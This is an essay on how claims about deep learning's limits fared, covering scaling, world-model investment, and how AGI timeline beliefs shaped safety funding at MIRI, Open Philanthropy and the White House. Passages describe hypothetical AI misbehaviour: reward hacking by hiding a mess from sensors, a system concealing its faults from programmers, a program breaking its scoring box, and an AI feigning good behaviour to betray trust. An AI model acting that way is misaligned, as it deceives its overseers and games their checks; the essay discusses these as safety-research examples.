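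Then pretraining sped up. More chips are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.05 relating loss to computing power, which implies that cutting a loss of 0.9 by 0.156 in a year would take about 45 times as much computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed by a factor of roughly three to four a year, which would still leave a more than tenfold increase to explain. This is only a rough check, because the exponent came from different text. OpenAI may have found unusually good methods or data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test text was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Raschka wants the same losses plotted against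 computing power, which would help separate the effect of larger budgets from that of better methods.

The old gap between loss and ability remains. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as observing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models with public weights, those with equal loss still became more capable over time, at about half the pace of the best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

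### A billion dollars against language models

Investors have meanwhile funded work based on the view that language models are not enough. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is eight times what Allen committed to AI2. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) puts the company's value before the investment at $3.5 billion, so the new investors received a little under a quarter of the company.

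AMI Labs argues that systems that generate predictions of the future, though "astonishingly successful" for language, work badly on data from cameras and other sensors because much of it is unpredictable. Anyone can predict that a pen balanced on your hand will fall when you let go, but nobody can predict every pixel of the next video frame. AMI therefore trains networks to turn sensor data into an abstract summary and to predict the next summary, leaving out details that cannot be known. The result is a world model, which a machine can use to predict the consequences of an action before taking it. AMI is still betting on deep learning, but on a different use of it.

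In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun also explained a calculation about data to Gamble, an investor in the company. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye sends the brain about a million bytes a second, so the child has received roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so the byte count overstates how much a child learns from seeing, and children born blind acquire common sense without any of this data.

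LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and programming, where he thinks reasoning is mostly symbol manipulation. This exception fits the results of 2026 and narrows his claim to everyday common sense and planning, which he thinks language models will never manage. His statement that they are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of actions looks too strong, given GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Controlling a factory or a robot is a harder test, and he may yet be right about that. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*, reports an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero found that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. A better picture should help with planning, but that planning has yet to be demonstrated.

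The investors gave mixed reasons for backing AMI. Denis Barrier of Cathay Innovation, one of the firms that led the round, called world models a fundamental shift, but he first mentioned his years of working with AMI's chief executive. Greycroft wrote in *Investing in AMI* that it believes the change could define the next frontier of AI. Nvidia also invested, but it sells chips to the language-model companies too, so its stake is poor evidence of which approach it expects to win.

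Other companies have raised or sought money for various kinds of world models. Odyssey raised $310M at a $1.45B valuation (Dotson, 2026), and Emulate, a startup of former DeepMind world-model researchers, was in talks to raise $700M (Dina, 2026). World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, agreed in September to join the chip maker AMD (World Labs, 2026).

### One bet or several

The argument for concentrating money is that some results appear only in very large systems, so a laboratory that divides its budget may get none of them. If a laboratory split its computing power equally among language models and nine other ideas, its language model's loss would be about 12% higher, given the exponent of 0.05. That difference matters because the loss at which OpenAI's models began to produce new mathematics was only 16% below GPT-4's. Scaling also appeals to managers because they can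 forecast part of the return. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in 2025 that companies love it as a low-risk way to invest.

Deep learning itself is the best example for funding research outside the main trend. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton, when most of the field had little interest in neural networks. A funder who backed only the leading method of 2004 would have missed it. But people remember the neglected idea that succeeded and forget the many that did not, which weakens the example. The programmes on common sense and neurosymbolic reasoning were also bets against the main trend, and systems they had not paid for soon overtook their best results.

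The two arguments apply to different funders. A company that already has a working method and enough money to enlarge it has good reason to concentrate its spending on that method. A public agency in 2026 cannot noticeably change the size of the largest models, so it can achieve more by funding research that companies are not already funding. World models no longer fit that description, because private investors now put billions into them. Lean, which depended heavily on volunteers, would have fit it for most of its history.

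## How beliefs about limits set priorities in AI safety

Companies and agencies spent the sums described in the last section on making AI more capable. People who worried about AI's dangers had far less money, and their views of deep learning affected how they wanted to spend it. If AGI needed discoveries that nobody had made, research on its dangers could perhaps wait, but if it might come from larger versions of existing networks, researchers could start by studying those networks.

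The White House and several safety researchers wrote down their reasoning in 2016 and 2017. In one case, a funder clearly lowered its estimate of a research programme because of a belief about the future of deep learning, but then gave the programme more money.

### From a missing ability to a low priority

The usual argument for putting off work on the dangers of AGI has four steps:

1. Today's networks lack an ability that AGI needs, such as common sense.
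2. More data and computing power will not supply it, so somebody has to discover something new.
3. Such discoveries take decades, so AGI is decades away.
4. Work on its dangers can therefore wait or, if it starts now, has to proceed without knowing how AGI will be designed.

The first step was largely true in 2016. The second is a claim that neural networks lack a part needed for certain abilities, and later results in language, mathematics and programming counted against it for many of those abilities.

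The third step would be weak even if the second were true, because nobody knows how long a future discovery will take. In October 2016, the White House endorsed the view that AGI was decades away. Anyone who thought then that language models needed a better design was right, but Google researchers introduced one, the transformer, eight months later, in June 2017.

"Decades away" is also usually a best guess, and someone who says it can still see a fair chance of AGI arriving much earlier. Suppose a researcher in 2016 thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and that the chance is the same in every year until it does. She is then giving it a 25% chance of arriving by 2026 (1 − 0.5^(10/24)). Someone who thinks several discoveries must follow one another would give a lower chance to the early years. But when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016,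 the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

The fourth step assumes that people will see AGI coming and can finish the safety work in time. Barack Obama made both assumptions in an interview with Wired. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If it was three or five decades off, he said, later generations would be "able to see it coming and figure it out". The quotation appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people.

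MIRI's page also has excerpts from letters answering a White House request for comments on AI. People with similar doubts drew different conclusions. Sven Koenig, writing for a computing society's special interest group on AI, said that superhuman AI was "decades away and might never be realized". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and high-school debate clubs. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI, but he called research on safer methods urgent and wanted the government to fund it. He wrote that AI systems were already making decisions faster than people could monitor them, for example in financial trading. People who doubt AGI can therefore still give safety a high priority, as long as they base the case for it on existing systems.

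### The White House report of October 2016

On 12 October 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described a "broad chasm" between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general AI. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". The covering letter said that AI with broad human-level intelligence was very unlikely in the next 20 years.

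One footnote gives the technical reason that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could extend a single solution to general intelligence. According to another, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

The Council also cited less reassuring evidence. Expert estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and in one survey half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. A review found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. That finding and Simon's mistake are reasons to distrust any predicted date for AGI, including "at least decades".

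The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It based this partly on the date and partly on the argument that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on what AI might later be able to do and how people could handle the difficulties.

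This argument is better than the one from distance, and it works for problems that grow gradually, because an agency that learns how to test driverless cars will be better at testing whatever comes next. It works badly for dangers that weak systems do not pose at all. For example, a system that understands what its programmers believe may have a reason to hide its faults from them, and regulators in 2016 had no such system to practise on.

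MIRI called the report "very promising" and highlighted the recommendation on long-term research, even though the Council had just set aside MIRI's main concern.

It is hard to show what spending followed the Council's recommendations. The Council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and, provisionally, $1.2 billion in 2016. Both figures predate the recommendations, and neither shows how much went to safety. A later budget request, for 2020, was $973.5 million, but it excluded defence, so the totals cannot show whether spending rose or fell. DARPA funded research on explaining the decisions of AI systems, but it issued the call for that research in August 2016, two months before the Council's report. A new president also took office three months after the report. The report is good evidence of what officials believed and recommended, but it does not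 show that the belief affected funding.

The belief lasted at least until June 2018, when two House subcommittees held a hearing on AGI. Representative Barbara Comstock opened by saying that "we are decades away" from such systems (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, 2018). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told her that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. He did not know whether more computing power, with modest improvements in algorithms, would produce AGI, but "we can't confidently rule it out". OpenAI had an interest in being taken seriously about AGI, but his claim was easier to defend than hers because he only had to show that the question was uncertain. He recommended that the government measure progress in AI, much as the Council had.

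### Would common sense make AI safer?

Some people instead saw the danger in what AI systems could not do. The National Science and Technology Council described a cleaning robot that is superhumanly good at mopping floors but does not know to keep a wet mop away from an electrical outlet. It summed up the safety problem as the question "how can we give intelligent machines common sense?"

Oren Etzioni, who ran AI2, used a similar example when describing its common-sense research to Ford (2019) in *The AI Paradox*. He said a program can play Go very well but won't notice if the room is on fire. The example suggests that common sense would make AI safer, a view close to one in DARPA's call. If that is right, Paul Allen's money for Project Alexandria was also safety funding.

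*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, used a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. Common sense would help with some of these much more than others.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Would common sense help? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Partly. It would know that vases break, but would still need a reason to avoid breaking them |
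| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that its sensors report a clean floor | Hardly. A robot that understands messes is better at hiding them |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can check every item | Partly. It could guess what people want to keep |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens | Mostly |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory as if it were an office | Mostly |

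The first two problems come from giving the robot the wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues point out that a wrong goal leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Etzioni's example fits the last two rows, where a machine does damage out of ignorance, but not a machine that knows what people want and has been trained to maximise something else. Common sense is probably necessary for a safe household robot, but it could make a robot with a bad goal more dangerous.

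Amodei and colleagues also avoided the dispute about when AGI would arrive. They thought talk of superintelligent machines could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", and chose five problems that researchers could study on the systems of 2016. Researchers who were sceptical about AGI could work on all of these problems. X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, told the White House in its own letter that the list was the right set of technical challenges.

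### What researchers said about priorities

Etzioni also argued that superintelligent AI was not a threat. AI2's *Oren Etzioni* page lists half a dozen articles and talks on the subject from 2016, including an MIT Technology Review article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". For that article, he asked AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% chose "in more than 25 years" or "never".

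Etzioni asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, but his headline was about whether they considered it a threat. A fellow who expected it in 30 years and was terrified of it would have counted as someone who saw no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made this objection in the same magazine six weeks later. Etzioni's article is a clear example of inferring "not a concern" from "decades away", an inference that the answers he collected cannot support.

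In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 48% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, and 12% wanted a lower one. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI within 45 years. When the survey was repeated in 2022, 69% wanted a higher priority.

The language researchers whom Michael and colleagues surveyed in 2022 were also more worried than their doubts about scaling would suggest. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding the development of AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field. Only 17% agreed with the strong claim about scaling, so at least about four in ten must have rejected it and still wanted the field to prioritize understanding AGI. The statement covers benefits as well as risks, so agreeing with it is not quite the same as supporting safety research.

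In the same survey, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The figure was 46% among women and 53% among respondents from under-represented minorities. Michael and colleagues suggest that these higher figures may reflect the harm that existing systems had already done to both groups. Some who disagreed with the statement commented that they would have accepted a milder wording. The statement does not mention AGI, and a badly designed system that lacked common sense could cause such a catastrophe if it controlled weapons.

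### MIRI's theory, and its turn to machine learning

Researchers who did not want to wait still had to choose what kind of AI to study. MIRI's best-known work was on theory that did not assume any particular design, but MIRI had not ruled out deep learning. In 2015 it explained that it did not distinguish between types of AI software and made no strong claims about when superintelligence would come. It wanted solutions that would help "regardless of their architecture".

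MIRI looked for problems of this kind by asking what it would still be unable to do if the task were far easier. For example, it asked how someone with a computer the size of Jupiter would write a program to pursue the simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible.

If an unbreakable box posed questions and scored the answers, a program to get high scores would be straightforward to write. It could treat every possible program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works, discard the guesses that did not match what it had seen, and give the answers that the rest predicted would score best. It would never have to look inside a guess. A program meant to make diamond would have no such scores to go by. It would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew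 how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power. If the box could be broken, the first program would have a problem too, because its best plan would probably be to open the box and make it give every answer top marks.

MIRI called part of this research "highly reliable agent design". It covered how a machine should reason about a world that contains the machine, how it should decide when others can predict its decisions, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

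MIRI's main precedent for developing theory first was chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess in principle, and Deep Blue beat the world champion more than four decades later. Deep Blue relied on concepts from Shannon's work, though it did not search every possible game the way his perfect player would. The precedent is encouraging but selective, because engineers had made neural networks very capable without much theory, as MIRI itself observed. MIRI took this as a reason to develop the theory, since trial and error would not be safe enough for a superintelligent machine. But the success of neural networks could also mean that the theory would not describe the first AGI.

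In 2016, MIRI started a second line of research in case advanced AI relied on methods like deep learning. Its talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* assumes that future systems will probably rely heavily on "something like deep learning" and that AGI may come within a couple of decades. The speaker was not confident of either assumption but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

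*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, sets out eight research problems in alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its operators intend. One problem is how to make a system detect when its training examples leave a question open. The paper illustrates this with an old story about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the story, all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks.

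Marcus's networks had the same difficulty when he trained them only on even binary numbers, because two rules fitted the examples equally well. A method called "Knows What It Knows" learning deals with simple cases. The learner keeps a set of rules that have done well so far and applies all of them to each new input. If their answers differ by more than a set amount, it refers the input to a person. For the input 15, one rule would have given 15 and the other 14, so the learner would have referred it to a person. The method works only for small or simple sets of rules, and it assumes that the true rule is among them. Marcus took the failure as a sign that networks needed other components, whereas Taylor and colleagues wanted a network that could detect when it might be about to fail.

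In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to a third set of projects, which involved more engineering. Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to continue. He was not referring to MIRI's theoretical work or its 2016 agenda.

### Christiano's case for prosaic AGI

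Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued in November 2016 that AI safety researchers should concentrate on what he called prosaic AGI, built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that AGI would be prosaic above 10%, though he stopped short of predicting it. He based this estimate on how surprisingly well learning algorithms with a lot of computing power had done against methods that require an understanding of how to think. Sutton made much the same observation in *The Bitter Lesson* more than two years later.

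Christiano gave several reasons for focusing so much on a possibility he might have thought unlikely. One was that researchers could start at once. They did not know the details of a future system, but they could already write programs that might become AGI if run with enough computing power. They could not yet write a program that would make such a system pursue human wishes.

He also replied to people who wanted to wait until the design of AGI was known, by putting a limit on how much researchers could gain from waiting. If an approach to alignment works for only one of several possible designs, and the most likely design has a one-in-four chance of being the right one, then knowing the answer in advance would make researchers at most four times as productive as working on that design now. This limit is reassuring only if researchers can already describe a design with a decent chance of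 being right. If AGI needs several discoveries that haven't been made, the most likely known design might have a one-in-a-thousand chance, which would raise the limit to a thousand times.

Christiano's other main reason was that early work matters most if AGI comes soon. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as it would be otherwise. For someone who is 90% sure that AI will not arrive that soon, the early case contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected value of an hour's work and the late case contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so more than half of the value comes from the case they think unlikely. A person could therefore accept that AGI was probably decades away and still reject the conclusion that safety work could wait. This result depends heavily on Christiano's guess. If the hour is only twice as valuable in the early case,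 that case contributes about 18% of the total.

Christiano and MIRI disagreed less about whether deep learning could reach AGI than about whether anyone could align the resulting system. According to Christiano, some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought alignment was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He replied that it is very hard to show that a problem cannot be solved, because that requires ruling out every possible solution. The same objection applies to most claims about what networks cannot learn. MIRI's claim was also hard to test, because it included no date or amount of effort after which the outcome would settle it.

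In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (August 2019), Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the alignment problem on paper in advance. He guessed that alignment failures would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, and that a thorough effort might halve this loss. If one more researcher could supply a thousandth of that improvement, it would save one part in 20,000 of the future's value, which he called "a good deal". He stressed that he had made up the numbers. He also said he would become more pessimistic if, for example, an AI behaved well to win people's trust and then betrayed them, despite modest efforts to prevent it.

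### Dewey's 10%, and the grants that followed

Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had to decide how much of each kind of research to support. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design in July 2017. He estimated about a 10% chance that the research, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

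He first put the chance at about 20%, considering the research alone. He had found no case in which a complete theoretical description of this sort had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of it, and a review of five of MIRI's papers by seven professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had been mostly unfavourable. He then halved his estimate because he thought another approach, training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, would probably work. He took this idea largely from Christiano.

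A forecast about deep learning affected the first stage. Dewey thought MIRI's theory was unlikely to apply to advanced AI, especially if advanced AI came soon, because it would then probably resemble the machine learning of 2017. Much of his remaining confidence in the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different. By this reasoning, someone who agreed with the critics of deep learning should have thought more highly of MIRI's theory than Dewey did.

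Soares replied that useful theory need not describe a whole system. Modern machine learning relies on probability theory, although hardly anyone builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. He also argued that small early mistakes can cause serious problems. His example was a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws.

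The 10% figure did not settle whether to fund MIRI. Dewey counted it against MIRI's theory that it was poor at drawing new researchers into AI safety. But other funders were neglecting the theory, and MIRI could use more money immediately. He thought MIRI was already about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

Three months later Open Philanthropy paid for it to grow. These were its main grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, with its two largest early grants for safety work on machine learning:

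| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 for one year |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| April 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |

The October 2017 grant raised MIRI's support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons, neither of which was a new forecast about deep learning. A leading machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics. Open Philanthropy had also funded so much other safety research by then that a larger grant to MIRI would no longer look like an endorsement of its approach over the rest.

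Open Philanthropy still gave far more overall to groups that worked on machine learning, as Dewey's assessment would suggest. But the OpenAI grant, which accounts for most of the difference, is a poor measure of its beliefs. Open Philanthropy said it expected to benefit mainly from the partnership, which gave it a seat on OpenAI's board. It also disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were advising it while they worked at OpenAI. Dewey had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's technical advisers when he judged MIRI's work, so his assessment and the grant were not independent evidence of where the field was heading.

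### The choices of 2016 in 2026

The White House's 20-year forecast has ten years left and may still prove correct. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but when Hong tested six leading models on tasks from real work, none met the standard for an employee. The technical reason behind the forecast has held up much less well. The National Science and Technology Council thought that each application needed its own methods, but a single pretrained network can now translate, write programs and prove theorems.

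The Council had also asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI was approaching. They most often mentioned transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to others. The report's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. Large language models passed that milestone within a few years, since one model does all three without separate training for each. Another milestone was a robot as good as a person at the full range of housework. This milestone would have given a late warning, because mathematics turned out to be easier for AI than cleaning a house. Obama was right that benchmarks could show general intelligence approaching, but his estimate of three to five decades now looks far too long.

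Christiano's bet on existing methods has been the most successful so far. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a network on human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for the first. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Starting early was not purely a gain for safety, because the method also made language models much easier to sell. It also leaves open a problem on Taylor and colleagues' list, which is that people cannot reliably reward work they cannot judge.

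Christiano expected prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, and his essay does not discuss language models, which get most of their knowledge from training to predict text. But today's systems are similar enough to those of 2016 that people who worked on machine learning then were studying the right kind of system.

MIRI's theory seems to have played little part in training or controlling these systems. Dewey had thought this outcome 90% likely, so it fits his estimate but is weak evidence that the number was right. MIRI changed direction again in 2023, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. They now found it more plausible that people could build a dangerous AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI within ten years.

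MIRI had thus moved towards Christiano's premise, from which he had concluded that existing kinds of network needed more technical work. But MIRI now thought such work very unlikely to succeed in time, and made its first priority an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

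## Why many of the claims failed and some held

Most critics of deep learning started from a real result, such as a network failing a test, and drew a wider conclusion than the result supported. Five mistakes account for much of this, and people who expected too much of AI made some of them too.

### Five mistakes

Minsky and Papert proved limits for networks with one adjustable layer, but readers applied those limits to every network. A result about one design applies to another only if both share the cause of the failure. Marcus's small networks could not copy odd binary numbers because the last digit never changed in their training examples. His result therefore applies to large networks whose training examples have the same gap, but not to all large networks.

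People also treated high benchmark scores as proof of the abilities the benchmarks were meant to measure. BERT did well on SWAG mostly by recognising machine-written endings, so its score misled people who took it as evidence of common sense. Critics make the same mistake when they treat a low score as proof that an ability is missing. Transformers did badly on COGS partly because researchers had stopped training them too early.

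Some forecasts varied one factor and held everything else fixed. The estimate that a score of 40% on MATH would take 10^35 parameters applied only if researchers changed nothing but model size. In practice, they also changed the training data, had models write out their steps, and took the most common of several answers. Such a calculation shows what resources one method needs, and researchers usually look for a method that needs fewer.

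Human infants understand a good deal about objects very early. This is good evidence that a network with little built in will need more examples, but weak evidence that it will never learn. If people are born with an ability, that shows only that evolution is one way to get it, and a network can train on far more text than any child hears. Manning and LeCun could both have been right about whether machines need such knowledge built in, since built-in structure reduces the data needed and enough data can sometimes replace that structure.

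Finally, people often did not specify what counted as part of the system. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the record on MATH in June 2023 as 69.6%. A few weeks later, a paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether to count the new result. One said that many competition problems become easy if a script can try a thousand possible answers. Another replied that the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a transformer could in theory contain one. The first answered that exams which ban calculators do not ban mental arithmetic. Both positions are reasonable, but a forecaster has to choose one before the result comes in.

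### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

Written steps raise the same question about what counts as part of the system, and theorists have worked out how much the answer matters. Suppose you give a transformer a list of one-way roads between towns and ask whether a driver can get from town A to town B. If it must answer without writing any steps first, the information passes through a fixed number of layers, however large the map is.

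*Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that circuits from a class called TC⁰ can closely approximate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. These circuits also have a fixed depth and are built from threshold units much like a perceptron's. The number of units grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the input. Computer scientists believe that no such circuits can answer the road question for maps of every size, though nobody has proved it.

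One way to solve the problem is to work in rounds, first finding every pair of towns joined by a route of at most two roads, then linking those routes together to get routes of up to four roads, then eight, and so on. The difficulty is that longer routes need more rounds, and ten rounds cover only routes of up to 1,024 roads. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve the problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Making the layers wider instead probably won't help unless the width grows impractically fast.

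The limit disappears if the model can write before it answers. It can list the towns it can reach from A, read the list back, add the towns reachable from those, and continue until B appears or the list stops growing. The proofs use the same idea. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes, the transformer writes down the state and memory of an imaginary computer after each step, then reads them back to work out the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) relates what a transformer can compute to how many steps it writes:

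| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer with fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Also anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading the input once |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |
| No limit | In idealised versions, anything a computer can compute |

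These theorems concern what weights can represent. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights, nor do they rule out a model with enough layers answering directly for every map up to some size. But experiments also suggest that writing out steps helps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 test in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of school word problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it had to answer directly.

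The critics who said that transformers could not reason through long problems had a point about transformers that answer in one pass, but they were wrong about the same networks when they can write out intermediate steps before answering.

### The 2016 milestones

Surveys that ask for dates avoid some of these mistakes because they record the test and the forecast before the result is known. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers in mid-2016 when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. The table shows when the respondents thought AI would have an even chance of success.

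| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 1 year too late |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a history essay that gets high marks at school | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by early 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
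| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by early 2023 | At least 1 year too early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2026 at the latest | At least 24 years too late |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Arguably 2026 | About 33 years too late |

The outcomes up to 2023 are partly subjective judgements by Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and Levermore (2023). Three months after ChatGPT's release, Levermore thought that AI still could not write the essay. The Putnam outcome is an inference from GPT-6 Astra's success on the much harder problems of FrontierMath. The date for the last task is only arguable because the task also required AI to come up with the theorems itself.

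Levermore judged that AI could do ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, only a little better than always answering 50%, although Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which hurt their score. They would have scored worse if all their dates had been 50% further away or a third closer. Writing and programming came sooner than they expected, while games and robotics took longer.

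Alexander was more impressed, because the researchers seemed to have predicted exactly when AI would be able to write a school essay. But whether they did depends on how the question was worded. Respondents who had to name the year by which AI would have an even chance of doing it gave 2023. Others had to give the probability for particular years. When Grace and colleagues combined both groups, the answer was 2026.

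When Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the forecasts were much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that were reached earlier than the new forecasts and none that were reached later. ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey, reached five that respondents had put four to ten years away. Respondents also expected AI to win at poker in 2027, eight years after it had done so. Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a problem of medium difficulty, and give the same number whenever they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later, half the shift we would expect under this explanation if nobody had learned anything new.

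The errors about mathematics were the largest and lasted longest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude.

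### Steinhardt's contest and the Persuasion Tournament

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had helped create MATH, paid for a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters had to predict the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The first results came in 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in the forecast |
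|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2, recognising what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The forecasters' miss on MATH was partly bad luck, because Google released Minerva's result on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had released it a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better. But they had expected about 52% in 2025, so they were still off by about three years.

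Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and did well. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

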